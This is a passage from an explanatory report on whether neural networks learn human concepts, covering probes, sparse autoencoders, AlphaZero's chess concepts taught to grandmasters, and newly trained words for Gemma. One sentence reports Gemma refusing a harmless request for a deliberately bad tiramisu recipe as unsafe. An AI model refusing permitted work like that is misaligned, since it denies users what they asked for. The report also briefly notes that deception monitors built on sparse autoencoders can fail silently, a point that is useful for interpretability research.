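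This is evidence that neural networks don't have to rely on patterns people can't see. It is weaker evidence that the remaining concepts are human. An attack searches for the easiest change that fools the network, so a design can block one kind of attack and leave the network open to another that nobody has tried. Researchers need to test such a classifier with metamers and with attacks designed for it before concluding that it recognises clouds and mountains as people do.

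### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben concludes in his review that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. His standard for representation, which is close to the one used here, requires that the network's activity track the concept and that its predictions depend on that activity.

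His evidence that networks learn human concepts comes partly from transfer learning, in which engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task. This works well with little new data, so the network must have learned something more general than the peculiarities of its first training set. That inference is sound, but general patterns need not be human ones. A subtle texture, for example, might be useful for many tasks. His other main evidence is TCAV, though he notes the weakness described earlier, that a direction may represent something else the chosen pictures share.

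He is much more doubtful that single units represent human concepts. Network Dissection could give a unit a label when the areas that activated it overlapped with the labelled areas by only 4 per cent (their intersection divided by their union). Even the best examples reached only about 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When later experiments removed units, accuracy on the relevant category fell by only about 8 per cent on average. These results cast doubt on the labels of individual units, but a network could still represent an airplane by a pattern spread across many of them.

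Freiesleben's main evidence for non-human concepts is adversarial examples, but some of these have a simpler explanation. In one case he cites, a model approved a loan after the applicant acquired a bird. People understand what a pet is, and the model's mistake was to treat owning one as a reason to lend. Freiesleben himself observes that models often get the importance or causal role of features wrong. A network that lets a panda's texture outweigh its shape may likewise be giving the wrong weights to two familiar features.

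The relabelled training set is stronger evidence, because the network learned from something people did not see. But people can describe the chessboard pattern in a sentence and learn to calculate it. By Freiesleben's definition, the pattern became a human concept as soon as someone used and explained it, and by this report's definitions it was already familiar or learnable. His conclusion is well supported if "non-human" means only that people do not normally use the concept, but the adversarial evidence does not show that people could not understand it.

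Freiesleben also speculates that most of the useful concepts are probably ones people do not use. That may be true of the concepts that could improve prediction, but we would still not know how many of them any particular network has learned.

### Why ordinary agreement is not enough

Suppose a person distinguishes cats from dogs by their shape and a network does so by the chessboard pattern. If the two methods agree on 99.9 per cent of ordinary photographs, a test on 100 photographs has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no disagreement. With 1,000, the chance is still about 37 per cent. Testing with pictures in which the shape and the pattern conflict is much quicker, but to make them a researcher must already suspect what the network is using.

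A strange error on a specially designed input shows that a network's method differs from an ideal one, or from ours, but the network may still have the human concept. People misjudge the lengths of the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of length. Researchers need further tests to tell whether the network has a different concept, gives the same concept a different weight, or detects it in an unusual way.

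How humanlike a network appears also depends on the comparison task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities based on a language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of pairs, while similarities based on lists of features the model had verified accounted for 89 per cent.

Instructions can also affect the comparison. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) tells models to consider only the object in each picture and ignore the background. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a similar instruction on people and found no detectable effect on their choices. But a network's choices might depend heavily on the background, which the instruction asks the model to leave out of its answer.

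Above all, someone has to choose the objects, and all 1,854 on the list, from "aardvark" to "zucchini", are things that people have a word for. The task can show how a network groups such things, but not whether it distinguishes two kinds of image noise, or two textures that people see as the same. A high score is good evidence that the network handles named objects much as people do. To find out what else the network distinguishes, researchers could take the pictures that score highest on its unnamed dimensions and test whether people can learn to predict which new pictures belong with them.

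## Finding distinctions that have no name yet

Probes, contrasting prompts and tests with named objects can only find distinctions that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, Pierucci and colleagues propose reversing the usual order. Researchers would first show that some structure in a network is stable and affects what the network does, and only then ask what it means.

### Searching without a concept

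The search starts with a structure, such as a direction, a curved surface or a pattern spread over several layers, that recurs across different prompts, datasets and preferably methods of finding it. Researchers then intervene on the structure and measure an outcome. The outcome doesn't have to be meaningful, as long as they can define it exactly and measure it the same way each time. In one of Pierucci and colleagues' invented examples, the intervention makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

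Almost any large change to a network's activations will alter its output, so the intervention has to be compared with other changes of the same size. Suppose that adding a candidate direction raises the share of requests a model refuses from 10 to 25 per cent. If random directions of the same length raise it to 22 per cent on average, only 3 of those 15 points are specific to the candidate. Random directions can also be too weak a comparison, because many of them point where real activations hardly vary, and changes there may have little effect on the output. The difference between two real activations, scaled to the same length, is often a better comparison. Removing a structure by setting activations to zero can also be a large change. If activations along a direction normally stay close to 50, zero is an extreme value rather than a neutral one.

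Once a candidate has passed, researchers repeat the test on data not used in the search. They then describe the structure's geometry, such as how many dimensions it has, which layers it persists through and what lies near it. This can make the final step, interpretation, much easier. For example, a researcher studying the network that added modulo 113 would have seen the circle if she had plotted all the numbers in the right plane, even without knowing any trigonometry.

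Pierucci and colleagues offer this as a programme for future work, and their examples of what it might find are hypothetical.

### Confirming a find on fresh data

A search that doesn't start from a concept has to test many candidates, and some will pass by luck. A test at the 5 per cent level passes about one in 20 candidates that have no effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates have a real effect and the test detects 80 per cent of those. It would pass about 16 real candidates and 49 false ones, so three-quarters of the finds would be false. Testing these 65 again on fresh data would leave about 13 real ones and two or three false ones.

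Measuring many outcomes makes this worse. If researchers check an ineffective candidate against 20 unrelated outcomes, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one test. They should choose the outcome and fix the procedure before running the second test. The new data should also differ in more than wording, because prompts written from the same template can share the same accidental pattern. For example, BERT's neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about songs only when every sentence came from Quora.

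Pierucci and colleagues suggest weighing the evidence with a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the results if the candidate has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if it only disturbs the network as any similar change would. Suppose similar changes alter the model's answer on 10 per cent of prompts, while the candidate alters it on 25 per cent. If we treat every possible rate for the candidate as equally likely beforehand, 5 altered answers out of 20 give a Bayes factor of only about 1.5, while 50 out of 200 give about 8 million. The factor researchers need depends on how many candidates they searched. If only 20 in 1,000 are real, the odds against any one of them start at 49 to 1, and a Bayes factor of 49 brings them to even.

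### Candidates from sparse autoencoders

An SAE can supply candidate distinctions because training one requires no list of concepts. Its weaknesses also matter less here than when it is used to watch for a known danger such as deception, where a monitor may fail without warning if the SAE has no feature for it. If the SAE misses an unnamed feature, researchers lose one possible discovery. They can still test each feature they do find, even if a second SAE trained from another seed produces a different list.

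Researchers would have to sort the features differently, because starting with the best-labelled ones would show them familiar distinctions first. To find unnamed distinctions, they could rank features by the effect of intervening on them, then study those with large effects and poor labels. Menon and colleagues' counting feature would drop out early, because its label was accurate and changing it did nothing. Researchers would also need a second test, because if a dictionary of 32,768 ineffective features were tested at the 5 per cent significance level, about 1,638 would pass by chance.

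People can also use an SAE to study texts rather than the network. Suppose a hospital wants to know what distinguishes the notes of patients who later return. A feature that is more active in those notes might suggest a pattern no doctor had considered, which doctors could then check in new notes. It wouldn't matter whether the network used the feature, because the discovery would be about patients.

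### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for unnamed distinctions. People have written about it for centuries, so the record of human concepts is unusually full, and the results of games show whether an idea works. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) first looked for human concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it could not have copied its concepts from people.

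AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A separate search procedure uses the network to look ahead along many lines of play. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to detect concepts in the network such as being in check, king safety and the threat of checkmate on the next move. They took some definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional program with human chess concepts written into its code, and wrote 116 others themselves.

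For comparison, the team used probes that read only the board or an untrained copy of the network, and these usually did badly. As the network trained, the original probes' accuracy on many concepts rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The relative piece values inferred from the network's estimates of a game's result also approached those that beginners learn.

These results are good evidence that people and a self-taught program can form some of the same concepts, at least in a highly structured game. They are weaker evidence about which concepts AlphaZero relies on, because a probe shows only that the information is present in the network.

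The match with human concepts was also incomplete. As AlphaZero became stronger, the probe for Stockfish's measure of threats improved and then got worse. Chris Olah's conjecture predicts a pattern like this when a network passes human level. But AlphaZero might also have encoded the same measure in a form a linear probe cannot read, or found a better measure of threats than Stockfish's. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 main layers. When the team split the activations of later layers into parts without using human labels, they could not explain most of them.

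The team also examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The team suspects that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, while Stockfish does so only in its search. Examining a probe's errors can therefore reveal something its makers were not looking for, though in this case the explanation was still a familiar one.

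Separate training runs sometimes gave different results. In one well-known opening, two runs strongly favored one of Black's replies and two others strongly favored another, though many experts consider the two moves equally good. A distinction found in one run could therefore be specific to that run.

### Looking for what human games lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) went on to search AlphaZero for knowledge that people did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in the network's activation space can represent, and looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

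To extract a vector, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that its search had considered and rejected. They looked for a sparse vector *v* that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the calculation must also require a minimum gap.

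Suppose a layer has three units and the minimum gap is 1. After one move, the activations are (2, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (1, 1, 0) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The smallest vector that works is (1, 0, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 2. Its last two entries are zero because those units aren't needed to tell the lines apart. With a single rejected line, many accidental differences could produce such a vector, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off at later moves.

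The researchers also chose to search positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of chess strength, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They concentrated on two late layers of the network. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. Human games spanned slightly more directions in the network's input, so the difference in that layer did not simply come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

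Many of the resulting vectors described known ideas or applied to only one position. To filter these out, the team tested whether a weaker network could learn from each vector. They collected positions that satisfied the vector's conditions and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

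Students trained on a concept's positions improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on the random positions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better training positions in general rather than from the particular concept.

A second filter tested for novelty:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σβᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σγᵢ*a*ᵢ‖².

The vectors *h*ᵢ are directions derived from the network's activations on human games, and *a*ᵢ are the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games. The numbers β and γ are those that give the closest fit. For example, if human games vary along the first two of three axes and AlphaZero's along the first and third, the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) has an error of 0.8² = 0.64 with the human directions and zero with AlphaZero's, so its novelty is 0.64. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions fitted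 it better regardless of how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both filters.

A high score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. Human players may still understand the concept but rarely use it, because it is risky or because the positions that call for it seldom arise in their games. Neither filter shows that AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the vector, so testing that would take an intervention.

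### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The team didn't name the concepts or tell the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

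| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king enough that White can give up the queen a few moves later and still come out better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the last four.

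Schut and colleagues reasonably describe the study as a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If we treat the concepts as independent, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which would put the average gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven.

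The grandmaster study also had no comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions might have taught the players to look for strange, quiet moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players this strong, who routinely look for such moves. A better check would be to teach some grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the team did with the student networks.

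The novelty of the concepts is also debatable. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", but Schut and colleagues say that parts of the concept behind the bishop puzzle were already known and that the novelty lay in combining them. If a chess player can describe the whole plan in existing terms, it is a new combination of familiar ideas. The case for a learnable concept depends on whether the positions share something more specific than those terms convey, and the team admits it is unsure exactly what they share.

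### New words for people and machines

Researchers who find a distinction that no word describes need a way to refer to it. A feature number is enough for a scientific paper, but nobody can use it in a conversation with the model. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words that people and models can both use. They also think a new word guards against hasty labels. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that the network's version of sentiment might differ from theirs.

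To add a new word *w*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give it an embedding *E*_w, the vector that stands for it in the model, and put the word into prompts. They pair each prompt *x* with a preferred reply *y*_c and a rejected reply *y*_r, and train only the embedding:

minimise over *E*_w the average of *L*(*x*, *y*_c, *y*_r).

The loss *L* is small when the model favours the preferred reply. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

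In the first experiment, the researchers asked Google's Gemma for answers of a stated length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met the requirement on new instructions. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, many more answers met it. They trained a second word to make answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. Ten truly random guesses would find it 69 per cent of the time. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

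In both cases, the researchers taught the model something people already understood. The experiments show that a single embedding can convey an instruction that ordinary wording had failed to, but they are not evidence that Gemma has concepts people lack.

A third experiment comes closer to that question. The team had Gemma score its own replies, then trained a word to stand for whatever distinguished the replies it scored highest from the rest. They then asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe and an "extremely not good" one, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma answered the first request effusively and refused the second on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often the replies Gemma scored lowest, so the word had captured part of how it scores replies. But the effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2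 for the second.

### Controlling a concept and understanding it

A person can use such a word without understanding it. The length experiment would have worked just as well if the trained word had meant "include more examples" to Gemma. An embedding picks up whatever separates the preferred replies from the rejected ones, just as a direction picks up whatever separates two sets of prompts. If the preferred replies also happened to be long, the word for "good" would partly mean "long".

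Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They argue that a word lets people find out more about the concept, because they can combine it with ordinary language. Someone who suspects that Gemma's "good" partly means "long" can ask for a good reply that is also short, and see whether Gemma still scores it highly. This argument is reasonable, but experimenting with a word produces understanding only if people learn to predict its effect. A simple test would be to have them write down their prediction before each new request.

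Another objection is that people do not need new words, because they can describe any concept in existing ones, however long the description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they could not easily talk about houses or form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but if a long description exists, a new word does not extend what people can understand.

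Asking the model what its new word means would be more direct. Researchers would need to check the answer, because language models can fluently explain things they do not know. They could put the model's definition into fresh prompts in place of the word. If the definition changed the replies in the same way as the word, it would capture at least part of what the word does. But a definition could pass this test and still mislead people, if the model responded to some association in it that no reader would notice. Researchers should therefore also test whether people can predict the model's replies from the definition alone.

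### What success and failure in teaching show

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable". Under the definitions used here, a concept can't be both. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then they are learnable and therefore not alien, even if later attempts to teach them to other people fail.

A failure to improve proves much less than an improvement does. The grandmasters' scores did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. But even if studying a concept doubled a grandmaster's chance of solving its puzzles, from 25 to 50 per cent, a test with four puzzles before and four after would show no improvement 34 per cent of the time. We would therefore expect about four or five such cases among 13 concepts, even if the grandmasters had learned every concept equally well.

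Even with more puzzles, a failure to learn a concept could still be due to poor teaching. The grandmasters had only four worked examples for each concept and no explanation of what connected them. The failure could also depend on the student, since a beginner would fail to learn many ideas that grandmasters use every day. Or there might be no single concept to learn, because the vector mixed two unrelated plans. In that case, teaching the plans separately might work immediately.

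People might predict the right answers by using a familiar idea that usually goes with the new one, just as the grandmasters might have learned only to look for surprising moves. To test for this, researchers could mix positions that fit the vector with equally surprising positions that do not, and ask people to sort them. This would also test whether people recognise the concept. Finding AlphaZero's move does not test that directly, because a strong player might calculate the move without the concept, or recognise the kind of position and still miss the move.

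Even a clear success with these 13 concepts would not show how many of AlphaZero's distinctions people could learn. The team kept only candidates that a weaker network could learn from, then chose some of the world's best players as students. This was sensible for a first attempt at teaching, but the filter would also have discarded any real concepts that were too hard for the weaker network.

The student networks could help explain later failures. Suppose people still scored at chance after thousands of examples, while a network learned quickly from the same ones. The examples would clearly contain what a learner needed, so the problem would be with the people or with how the researchers presented the examples. If people's scores were still rising slowly when the study ended, the more likely explanation would be that they needed more time.
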